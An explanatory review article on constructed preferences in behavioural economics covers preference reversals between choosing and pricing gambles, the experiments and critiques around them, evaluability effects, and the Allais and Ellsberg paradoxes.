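# Constructed preferences and the psychology of human choice

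## What does it mean to say that a preference is constructed?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or making a choice, so the task and its context help shape it. The idea comes from psychology and conflicts with an assumption that economists usually make. *Anomalies* (Rabin and Thaler, 2001) says that economists differ from other social scientists in believing that rational agents with "stable, well-defined preferences" can account for nearly all behaviour. On that assumption, a choice reveals a preference that the person already had. From the late 1960s, psychologists collected cases that fit the assumption badly. They began with gambles, where many people chose one of two bets and then put a higher price on the other. In other experiments, people's answers changed with the wording of the options and with what else was on offer. In 1995, *The Construction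 of Preference*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, said that a main theme of two decades of research was that people often construct their preferences as they state them.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

The standard account starts from a person's ranking of options, where A ≽ B means that she finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B, she is indifferent between the two when B ≽ A also holds, and otherwise she strictly prefers A. The ranking counts as a preference ordering when it is complete and transitive. It is complete if A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two options, and transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C.

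Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems, because someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each improvement. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the same stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument works only if she will always pay for the next swap, however much she has already spent, and critics have questioned that assumption.

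Utility assigns each option a number so that u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For any finite list of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such numbers exist (infinite sets need a further condition). Only the order of the numbers is meaningful. They don't measure pleasure, and utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 900, 7 and 1.

Explaining choices between gambles takes more than a ranking of outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) use the example of choosing between $800 for certain and a gamble with an 85% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850. A person who takes the $800 gives up $50 on average for certainty, and economists call her risk averse. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained such choices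 by proposing that people weigh the subjective value of money rather than the amount. If her utility for a sum is its square root, the sure $800 is worth 28.3. The gamble's expected utility, the sum of its outcomes' utilities multiplied by their probabilities, is 0.85 × 31.6 = 26.9. So she takes the $800, and would have taken any sure amount above $722.50. The gaps between utilities now matter as well as their order. Squaring all her utilities would leave her ranking of sums of money unchanged but would make her choose the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, including a disputed one called independence, chooses as if to maximise expected utility.

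People also choose differently when they face the same two options on different days. Random utility models can account for this while still assuming a settled preference. Each option has a fixed average utility, but a new random amount adds to it at every choice, and the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. In the logit model, the most common version, the chance of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two averages. The person picks A 73% of the time when d = 1 but only 52% of the time when d = 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Inconsistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a preference is constructed.

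### What should not change a preference

If a person's answers reflect a single ranking of the options, equivalent ways of measuring their preferences (elicitation methods) should all give that ranking. This requirement is called procedure invariance. Slovic compares measuring preferences to weighing objects. The same object is heavier whether two objects are compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing each one is like using the sliding scale.

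Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. For example, a train that arrives on time nine days in ten is late one day in ten, and a commuter's decision to take it should not depend on which figure the railway advertises.

Context independence requires that the ranking of two options not depend on which other options are available. If a diner prefers fish to chicken, adding a third dish to the menu may lead her to order that dish, but it should not lead her to order chicken.

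People can violate these requirements without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Her choices formally violate context independence, but taking the last piece of fruit is arguably a different option from taking one of two pieces, and her preferences are consistent when the options are described that way. Much of the dispute over particular experiments is about whether the two questions were equivalent for the people who answered them.

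### How researchers measure preferences

The simplest way to measure a preference is choice, in which the experimenter offers two or more options and records which one the person takes. In rating, the person marks each option's attractiveness on a scale. In pricing, the person states either her willingness to pay (WTP), which is the most she would give to obtain something, or her willingness to accept (WTA), which is the least she would take to give it up. According to the standard account, the two should be close for a cheap object such as a mug, since owning one hardly changes how rich anyone is.

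Haggling habits can distort the prices people state in a way that doesn't affect their choices, because a buyer who hopes for a bargain names less than the thing is worth to her. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a remedy in 1964. The buyer states her willingness to pay (WTP), and then a random device draws a price. She buys at the drawn price only if it is at or below the figure she stated, so her figure affects whether she buys but not how much she pays.

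Suppose a mug is worth $6 to a buyer. If she says $8 and the draw is $7, she must pay $7 for a mug worth $6 to her. If she says $4 and the draw is $5, she misses a mug she would gladly have bought at that price. If the draw isn't between her stated price and $6, misstating her value makes no difference. So naming $6 is never worse than naming another price, and is sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to sellers, who state a WTA and sell whenever the draw is higher. The procedure gives people a reason to report their value honestly, but it assumes that they have one, so the guarantee no longer holds when a buyer is unsure what the mug is worth to her.

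### Three umpires

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to distinguish three views of what values are, and Slovic opened his article with it. The first umpire says, "I call them as I see them." On this view, values exist, much as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, a value doesn't exist until a person makes the judgment. Tversky and Thaler thought that the evidence on preference reversals fitted this third view best.

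Slovic himself limits the view that preferences are constructed to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult for these options, so they construct a preference using whatever method the task encourages. They may start from a salient number and adjust it, go by the attribute that matters most, ignore whatever the options have in common, or rethink the problem until one option looks better on every count. Because different tasks encourage different methods, the same person can rank the same options differently.

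Whether people already have values or construct them when asked matters a good deal in practice. If people have a value for clean air but report it badly, the designers of a survey need to reduce the error, but if the survey helps to create that value, they have to decide what a well-made value would look like. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) takes the second view, treating measurement as architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" for it. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher MacLean about informed consent in medicine, which is that a doctor who lays out the treatments and asks the patient to decide is already helping to form the preference that the doctor means to respect.

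### A strong thesis and a weak one

*Values and preferences* (2011), a review of this literature, distinguishes two senses of "constructed". A preference may change with context, or a person may calculate it at the time of choice. The review argues that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context affects nearly every part of judgement. In the second sense, construction is a matter of degree. Neither sense settles what preference, if any, a person had before being asked, and two different theses address that question.

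The strong thesis is that the person had no preference between the options until someone asked. The weak thesis is that she had partial preferences, which the context completed. For example, she may reliably want both a higher salary and a shorter commute but have no fixed rate at which she would trade minutes for dollars. To choose between two jobs, she has to settle on a rate, and the way the question is presented influences which rate she chooses. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them."

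A formula that Tversky and Itamar Simonson published in 1993 makes the difference easier to see. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, present it as one way of combining stable and constructed preferences:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is the value that governs the choice of option x from the set S, v(x) is the value x has regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is what the other options add to or subtract from that value, and θ is the weight on g. If θ = 0, context independence holds. Under the weak thesis, v remains and θ is greater than zero. Under the strong thesis, v in effect drops out and V depends only on the context.

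The strong thesis is hard to believe as a general claim, because almost everyone prefers more money to less, however one asks. Kivetz and colleagues add that some of the favourite demonstrations of construction depend on a prior preference. An inferior decoy can make a similar but better option more attractive only to someone who already sees that the decoy is inferior. They also quote Bettman, Luce and Payne, who are leading constructionists, as conceding in 1998 that "preferences are not always constructed". The strong thesis is more plausible for trade-offs that people have never had to make, such as accepting a tax rise to protect a wetland.

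A rival to both theses is that an apparent gap in someone's preferences may hide a complete ordering that she has yet to find, by reflection or by trying things out. The economist Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. Daniel Kahneman rejected it, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Under the weak thesis, by contrast, the gap could be filled in several ways, none of which was the right one all along.

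### What evidence could decide

The most direct test is whether different methods of measuring a preference agree. If a person ranks the options the same way when choosing, rating and pricing them, one stable ordering easily explains the agreement. If the strong thesis is right, the agreement must be luck or come from some cue that all the methods share. Under the weak thesis, the methods should agree when one option is better on every attribute and disagree when the person must trade one attribute against another.

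*Preference construction and preference stability* points out that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction. A person who gives the same answer a month later may have kept her preference, or she may have built it again from the same materials. Her answer would be better evidence of a kept preference if it stayed the same after the wording or the method changed. Kivetz and colleagues complain that most experiments never check whether their effects last.

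Random error can make preference reversals run mostly in one direction, even when nobody's preferences are constructed. Suppose that everyone in a group truly prefers A to B, but that they make mistakes 5% of the time when choosing and 30% of the time when pricing. Then 28.5% of them will choose A and price B higher, while only 3.5% will do the opposite. But as long as each method gets people's preferences right more than half the time, errors of this sort cannot change which option comes out ahead. A switch in the majority, in a direction that researchers predicted beforehand, is therefore much better evidence of construction than a count of inconsistent people.

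In a 1993 experiment that Slovic describes, Irwin and colleagues predicted how people's preferences between cleaner air and a better computer would depend on whether they chose between them or priced them. They expected people to favour the air when choosing, because choosing calls up reasons and the reasons for clean air are nobler, and to favour the computer when pricing, because computers have familiar prices. Of the respondents, 41% chose the air but put the higher price on the computer. Simple noise gives no reason to expect that direction over the other. Even so, the result does not show that these people had no view about clean air. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often matters but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects the narrower fact that people find absolute values and trade-offs hard to judge, and so rely on whatever comparison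 is at hand. His view is close to the weak thesis. Kivetz and colleagues, who largely side with him, admit that it is currently difficult to test whether a given choice came from an inherent preference or a constructed one.

### Effect sizes and publication bias

Most of this evidence compares groups of people who answered different versions of a question. An effect size measures how large the difference between groups is. One such measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If one group would pay $6 for a mug on average and another $5, and the standard deviation is $4, then d is 0.25. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

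A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects compatible with the data. The method used to calculate it captures the true effect in 95 out of 100 samples. With 100 people in each group, the interval around an effect of 0.25 runs from about −0.03 to 0.53, so the data do not rule out zero. With 1,000 people in each group, it runs from 0.16 to 0.34.

A meta-analysis averages the effects from many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. The average is only as good as the set of studies included, and journals have tended to print significant results more often than null ones. This publication bias can severely inflate the average. If the true effect is 0.2 and each study has 50 people per group, a result is significant only when the estimate is about 0.4 or higher. If journals printed only significant findings in the expected direction, every published estimate would be at least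 about twice the true effect, and averaging them would not correct the error. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on guesses about which studies are missing. Large replications avoid the problem when researchers commit to publishing whatever they find.

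## Why do people choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other?

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks two options one way under one elicitation method and the other way under another. The best-known case involves pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used this pair:

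- The P bet (P for probability) offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- The $ bet offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

Suppose a woman can play only one of these bets and picks the P bet. An experimenter then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, and she says $3.95 for the P bet and $7 for the $ bet. Either choice would have been reasonable, and so would either order of prices. But if the $ bet is worth more to her, she should have chosen it.

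Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted this pattern from their 1968 finding that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices they set depended mainly on the money at stake. If one bet has better odds and the other has a bigger prize, people should therefore choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

### The first experiments and the casino

In the first of their three experiments, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between bets and, about an hour later, named a minimum selling price for each. They chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced the $ bet higher 88% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the P bet, 127 of the students gave the $ bet the higher price. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and these ratings were as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when the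 two agreed, so they weren't simply indifferent.

In the second experiment, students gave buying prices instead of selling prices. Sellers had priced the $ bets $3.56 above expected value on average. Buyers showed no such excess and reversed their preferences less often. The experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to see what influenced choices and prices. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the two prizes affected prices but was almost uncorrelated with choices.

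The third experiment tested 14 students individually, for real money, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to encourage honest prices. Each student made every choice and stated every price three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of their interview with one man, who always chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600. He priced the first bet at 400 points each time, and the second at 500, 650 and then 550. Eleven students had reversed at least once, and the experimenters tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more after learning how someone could use their answers as a money pump. The other two said their answers reflected how they really felt.

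In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the study at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game. The 44 players, seven of whom were dealers themselves, completed 53 games with their own money. A chip was worth 5 cents in most games, and the results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

Half of the casino bets were unfavourable. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected players pricing an unfavourable $ bet to focus on the large possible loss and so pay too much to avoid the bet. They therefore predicted that players would choose the $ bet but give the P bet the higher (less negative) price. This was a useful check because players who inflated their prices out of habit, or who wanted to keep playing, would produce reversals only with favourable bets.

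| Experiment | Stakes and price | Predicted reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | Imaginary, selling | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | Imaginary, buying | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, third | Real, selling | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | Real, selling | 81% | 10% |
| Casino, unfavourable bets | Real, selling | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices that could have led to that kind of reversal. For favourable bets, for example, the predicted rate is the share of P-bet choices in which the same person priced the $ bet higher. The last row is the least reliable of the casino results because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly ones where a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

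### Grether and Plott try to explain it away

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments that they had "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They began with thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. Slovic lists the main ones that their experiments addressed:

- People might not think hard about imaginary bets, so Grether and Plott offered special incentives.
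- Winnings from early bets might change how people valued later ones, and the order of the tasks might matter, so they controlled for both.
- People who were indifferent might have picked the P bet only because they had to pick something, so the new experiments let them say that they were indifferent.
- Sellers might ask for more than their true minimum out of a habit of bargaining, so Grether and Plott tested for strategic pricing.
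- People might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study, so economists ran it.

The reversals persisted through all of this. That left Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation, that people work out a price differently from the way they make a choice. Grether and Plott went further and suggested that people may not be optimising anything, even in the simplest choices. That doesn't follow from the evidence, because a person could weigh odds and prizes consistently within each task but differently between tasks.

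Other economists tried stronger incentives. In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and still found many reversals. In the same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of participants, which reduced the rate of reversals somewhat. Reversals finally disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Are the preferences circular, or do the prices not match the choices?

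The woman's answers appear to form a circle. With ≻ for strict preference and ∼ for indifference, they are:

P bet ≻ $ bet ∼ $7 ≻ $3.95 ∼ P bet

One possibility is that her preferences really are intransitive. In the early 1980s, Loomes and Sugden, and separately Fishburn, developed theories that allow this. The other possibility is that she doesn't regard her prices as equal in value to the bets, so the ∼ signs are wrong and procedure invariance fails.

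Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell these apart in 1990, by adding a sum of money that they had fixed in advance. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The participant chooses between the P bet and the $ bet.
2. She states a cash price for each bet.
3. She chooses between each bet and the fixed sum.
4. The researchers select the cases where she chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher, and gave prices on either side of the fixed sum.

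Suppose the sum is $5. According to the woman's prices, she should prefer the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet. Her actual choices show where the inconsistency lies:

| $ bet or $5? | P bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | $5 | Intransitive preferences |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| $5 | P bet | She did both |

Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40–50%. Slovic reports that intransitive preferences explained only 10% of these reversals. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the $ bet alone. The remaining quarter or so came from underpricing the P bet, either alone or together with overpricing the $ bet.

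"Overpriced" here means only that the price was too high to match the person's choices. The experiment doesn't show that the choices reveal the person's true preference and the prices distort it. Someone who trusted the prices could equally say that the person chose the $ bet too rarely.

### Why money counts for more in a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, but not far enough. Getting from the prize to the expected value takes an adjustment of 5 cents for the P bet, which has a $4 prize, and $12.06 for the $ bet. Someone who made three-quarters of each adjustment would price the P bet at $3.96 and the $ bet at about $7. Someone choosing between the bets has no such starting point, because she can compare their odds and their prizes directly.

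Slovic, Griffin and Tversky later proposed a more general principle, called scale compatibility, that an attribute carries more weight when it is on the same scale as the response. Converting odds into dollars takes effort and introduces error, and asking people for a dollar figure draws their attention to the dollar amounts in the bet. When they replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

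The principle should also apply to payments without risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but put a higher immediate cash value on the later one 75% of the time. In a 1989 study, Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record what people looked at. People whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference.

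Scale compatibility can't be the whole explanation, since a quarter of responses still reversed when the prizes weren't money. A second principle, the prominence effect, is that the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. In a matching task, a person fills in a missing figure to make two options equally good. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic demonstrated the effect in 1988 with two road-safety programmes. One saved more lives, but at a higher cost per life, and 67% of people chose it. Other people were given the same problem as a matching task. Some had to fill in the cost of the programme that saved more lives, which was $55 million in the original problem. Someone who answered $40 million would presumably reject that programme at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured it.

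Choosing the programme that saves more lives is easy to justify and doesn't require anyone to decide how much money a life is worth, whereas matching does. Pricing a bet is also a kind of matching, because the person has to find a sum of money that is as good as the bet. If the chance of winning is the more prominent attribute, it should count for less in the price than in the choice.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, by Fischer and Hawkins (1993), shows that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute both when they chose and when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other. They did so less often when matching options or stating their value in money, and ratings fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins concluded that the important division is between qualitative and quantitative tasks.

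Contingent weighting puts these ideas into a model where the weight on each attribute depends on the task. A simplified version scores each bet as follows:

score = w × (chance of winning) + (1 − w) × (prize ÷ $16)

If w is 0.6 when the woman chooses, the P bet scores 0.69 and the $ bet 0.60. If w falls to 0.4 when she sets prices, the scores are 0.55 and 0.73. She likes better odds and bigger prizes in both tasks, but she trades one for the other at a different rate, which fits the weak thesis of construction. A model with freely adjustable weights could fit almost any reversal after the fact. Scale compatibility and prominence make the model testable because they imply which way the weights will shift.

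### Could the procedure or random error be to blame?

Some economists argued that the reversals came from the way experimenters paid people. Experimenters often pay for one decision drawn at random, which turns the whole session into one large gamble. Holt pointed out in 1986 that people who violate the independence axiom may not treat each decision in such a gamble as if it stood alone. (The axiom says, roughly, that a component shared by two gambles should not affect which one a person prefers.)

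Karni and Safra made a related argument about the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure in 1987. If the woman names $7, she receives the drawn price when it is at least $7 and otherwise plays the bet, so she is choosing a two-stage gamble when she names a price. If her preferences violate the independence axiom, the best price for her to name may not be what the bet is worth to her. She could then have transitive preferences and still appear to reverse them.

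The 1990 experiment doesn't refute this argument, since Karni and Safra would also expect most reversals to come from prices that don't match choices. Reversals without any payment procedure are better evidence against it. The first experiment in 1971 used imaginary bets, so no payment procedure could have misled participants, yet it produced the highest rate of predicted reversals in the table above. Reversals also occurred with delayed payments, where neither option involved any risk. The casino study is also hard to reconcile with Holt's objection, because players played every bet they chose, not just one drawn at random.

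Random error is harder to dismiss, because mistakes in pricing can make reversals run mostly in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a proportion p of people truly prefer the P bet and each task has its own error rate, whichever bet a person prefers. Let a be the share of responses that favour the P bet in both tasks and d the share that favour the $ bet in both. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies:

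p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ (a + d − b − c)

In the first experiment, a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, which makes p(1 − p) about 0.29. This is impossible, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when people are evenly split. The other two experiments also gave impossible values, so this model fails.

A more realistic model would allow larger errors for the $ bet. Nobody should ask more than $4 for the P bet, so it can hardly be overpriced, while a careless price for the $ bet could be as high as $16. The man in the transcript fits this pattern, since his price for the P bet never changed and his price for the $ bet varied by 150 points. But even his lowest price for the $ bet was 100 points above his price for the P bet. Random error also does not obviously explain why reversals are less common when the prize is a dinner. Collins and James (2015) argue that response mode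 and random choice together explain reversals, which fits the evidence better than error alone.

### Judging options together and apart

People usually see two bets side by side when they choose but one at a time when they set prices. One student in 1971 said that his view of the $ bet had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something". Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that this difference can reverse preferences even when the response stays the same. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries:

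- Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new.
- Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

Students who saw both offered more for B. Students who saw only A offered $24 on average, and those who saw only B offered $20. Scale compatibility can't explain the switch, because everyone stated a price. Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously a defect.

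The difference between the two separate groups wasn't statistically significant on its own, although the overall shift between joint and separate evaluation was. A second study, with 112 students, was a better test because Hsee measured how easy each attribute was to judge. The students set salaries for programmers. One candidate had better grades, and the other had more experience with a particular programming language. The students said the grades were easier to judge than the experience. Among those who saw only one candidate, the programmer with better grades received clearly higher offers, as Hsee predicted. Those who saw both offered more to the experienced programmer, though in this study the weak difference was the one in joint evaluation.

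Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many reversals of this kind, some of which may not involve a change of preference. A student who learns that another dictionary has 20,000 entries also learns how the one with 10,000 compares, and she may have wanted a fuller dictionary all along. The bets are different because people know the odds and the prizes both when they choose and when they set prices.

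Missing information explains another of Hsee's results less convincingly. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Those who saw only the larger set could have ignored the broken pieces and counted the 31 intact ones.

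## Do people follow the axioms of expected utility?

Preference reversals appear when researchers compare choices with prices. Expected utility theory also makes predictions about choices alone, and the best-known evidence against it concerns the independence axiom. Suppose a person likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B. The axiom says that mixing both with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, should not change that ranking. In symbols, for any gambles A, B and C and any probability p greater than zero:

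A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

Here pA + (1 − p)C means playing A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose a man prefers a theatre ticket to a concert ticket. He names one of the two, and a friend tosses a coin. On heads he gets the ticket he named, and on tails he gets a book. He should name the theatre ticket, since he gets the book on tails either way. Expected utility obeys the axiom because C adds the same amount, (1 − p) times its expected utility, to both sides.

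### Allais's two choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices that would test the axiom. In the version below, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize, in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and then choose D over C. No utility function allows both answers. Set u(0) = 0. Choosing A over B implies:

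u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), and so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500)

Choosing D over C implies the opposite:

0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100)

The table shows how the answers violate independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same whether a person picks A or B, and the same whether she picks C or D, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. For those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

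Allais did not think it was irrational to answer this way. He chose enormous sums and a certain gain to bring out what he called complementarity, meaning that the value of one outcome in a gamble can depend on the others. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who picks D and draws ticket 1 was probably going to get nothing anyway. If getting nothing counts as a different outcome in each case, the answers are consistent, as the dinner guest's were when she refused the last apple. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, they can reconcile expected utility with any choices.

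In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) tried a version with hypothetical sums closer to a month's income. Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenters removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred the 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Sixty-one percent of respondents made both majority choices.

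### The common-ratio effect

Allais's article also contained a simpler test, in which the second choice divides the probabilities in the first by a common factor. Kahneman and Tversky reported several examples:

| Majority answer in the first choice | Majority answer after scaling down |
|---|---|
| 80% took 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000 | 65% took a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 |
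| 78% took a week in England for certain over a 50% chance of a three-week European tour | 67% took a 5% chance of the three-week tour over a 10% chance of the week in England |
| 86% took a 90% chance of 3,000 over a 45% chance of 6,000 | 73% took a 0.1% chance of 6,000 over a 0.2% chance of 3,000 |

In the first row, preferring the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000), so u(3,000) ÷ u(4,000) is greater than 0.8. Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means that 0.25 u(3,000) < 0.20 u(4,000), so the same ratio is less than 0.8. The second choice mixes a 75% chance of getting nothing into both options of the first, which should make no difference under the independence axiom. The same 95 people answered both questions, so at least 45% of them must have given both of these contradictory answers.

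Kahneman and Tversky attributed the results in the first two rows to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to sure outcomes. That can't explain the third row, where no outcome is certain. Their broader explanation was probability weighting, in which people treat stated probabilities as if they were larger or smaller than they are.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which, unlike in Allais's gambles, some of the odds are unknown. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A woman first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. She then chooses between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

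People usually bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. If we assume only that someone who answers this way prefers the bet she thinks more likely to win, her first answer implies that P(red) > P(black). Her second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). To justify both bets, she would have to believe that there are fewer than 30 black balls and also more than 30. Yellow plays the same role as tickets 12–100 in Allais's problem, because within each choice it pays the same whichever bet she takes.

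She knows the odds of both her bets, one-third for red and two-thirds for black or yellow. Economists call unknown odds ambiguous. Ambiguity aversion is preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a way that no assignment of probabilities can justify.

In experiments with urns like this, about half of participants, or somewhat more, are typically ambiguity averse. Many of the others are neutral, and some are ambiguity seeking, meaning they prefer the unknown odds. Ambiguity seeking becomes more common when a win is unlikely. Suppose one urn has ten balls in each of ten colours and another has 100 balls in unknown proportions of the same colours. Many people betting on a single colour choose the second urn, which can hold at most ten fewer balls of their colour than the first but might hold ninety more. Ambiguity seeking is also common when people face a likely loss.

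One explanation for people's aversion to ambiguity is that they have trouble with compound lotteries, gambles whose prizes are other gambles. For example, someone draws a number from 0 to 10, puts that many red balls into an urn and adds black balls to make ten. The chance of drawing red is 50%, the same as with five balls of each colour. A person who values the two urns equally is said to "reduce" the compound lottery. Halevy (2007) found in *Ellsberg Revisited* that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were closely linked. One group of participants reduced compound lotteries and were neutral about ambiguity. Two other groups each showed a different link between the two attitudes, consistent with a different theory of ambiguity.

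Failure to multiply probabilities seems to explain only part of ambiguity aversion. It might play a role because a person can treat an urn with unknown contents as a compound lottery, by imagining an earlier draw that decided what went into it. To the extent that people then multiply wrongly, ambiguity aversion looks more like a mistake than a preference. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most participants, who included policy makers as well as students, reduced compound lotteries correctly when the odds were known and simple. The way people treated compound lotteries was much more strongly linked to the way they treated ambiguity when they had to judge the odds of the earlier draw themselves. In 1992, Bernasconi and Loomes replaced the unknown mixture in Ellsberg's urn with a compound lottery and found fewer Ellsberg-type answers than ambiguity usually produces, according to *Experiments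 on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*.

### Which designs produce the Allais patterns?

Two reviews reanalysed the choices from earlier experiments. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) covered 81 experiments on Allais's original problem. The usual pattern (A and D) was significantly more common than the reverse (B and C) in 38 experiments, the reverse predominated in 16, and neither predominated in 27. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found the usual common-ratio effect in 85 of 143 designs, the reverse in 15 and no effect in 43. Publication bias may be less of a problem here than in most reviews, because many of the experiments were about something else and included these choices incidentally.

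The size of the prizes strongly affects how often people violate expected utility. In a Dutch study by Huck and Müller, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 34% of a representative sample gave the usual Allais answers when the prizes were imaginary millions, and 16% gave the reverse. When the top prize was about $28, the figures were 15% and 6% with imaginary money, and 19% and 7% with real money. In that study, reducing the prizes changed the results far more than paying them for real did. Among students playing for the small real prizes in a laboratory, only 8% violated expected utility in either direction.

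How the gambles are described also matters. In 1989, John Conlisk found the usual pattern in 44% of participants and the reverse in 7%. When he presented the same prizes and odds as three-step gambles, the figures were 11% and 17%. This result bears more directly on whether people construct their preferences than Allais's paradox does. Someone with a fixed preference for certainty could choose A and D every time, violating independence but none of the invariance requirements. If her answers change when the same gambles are divided into steps, she violates description invariance.

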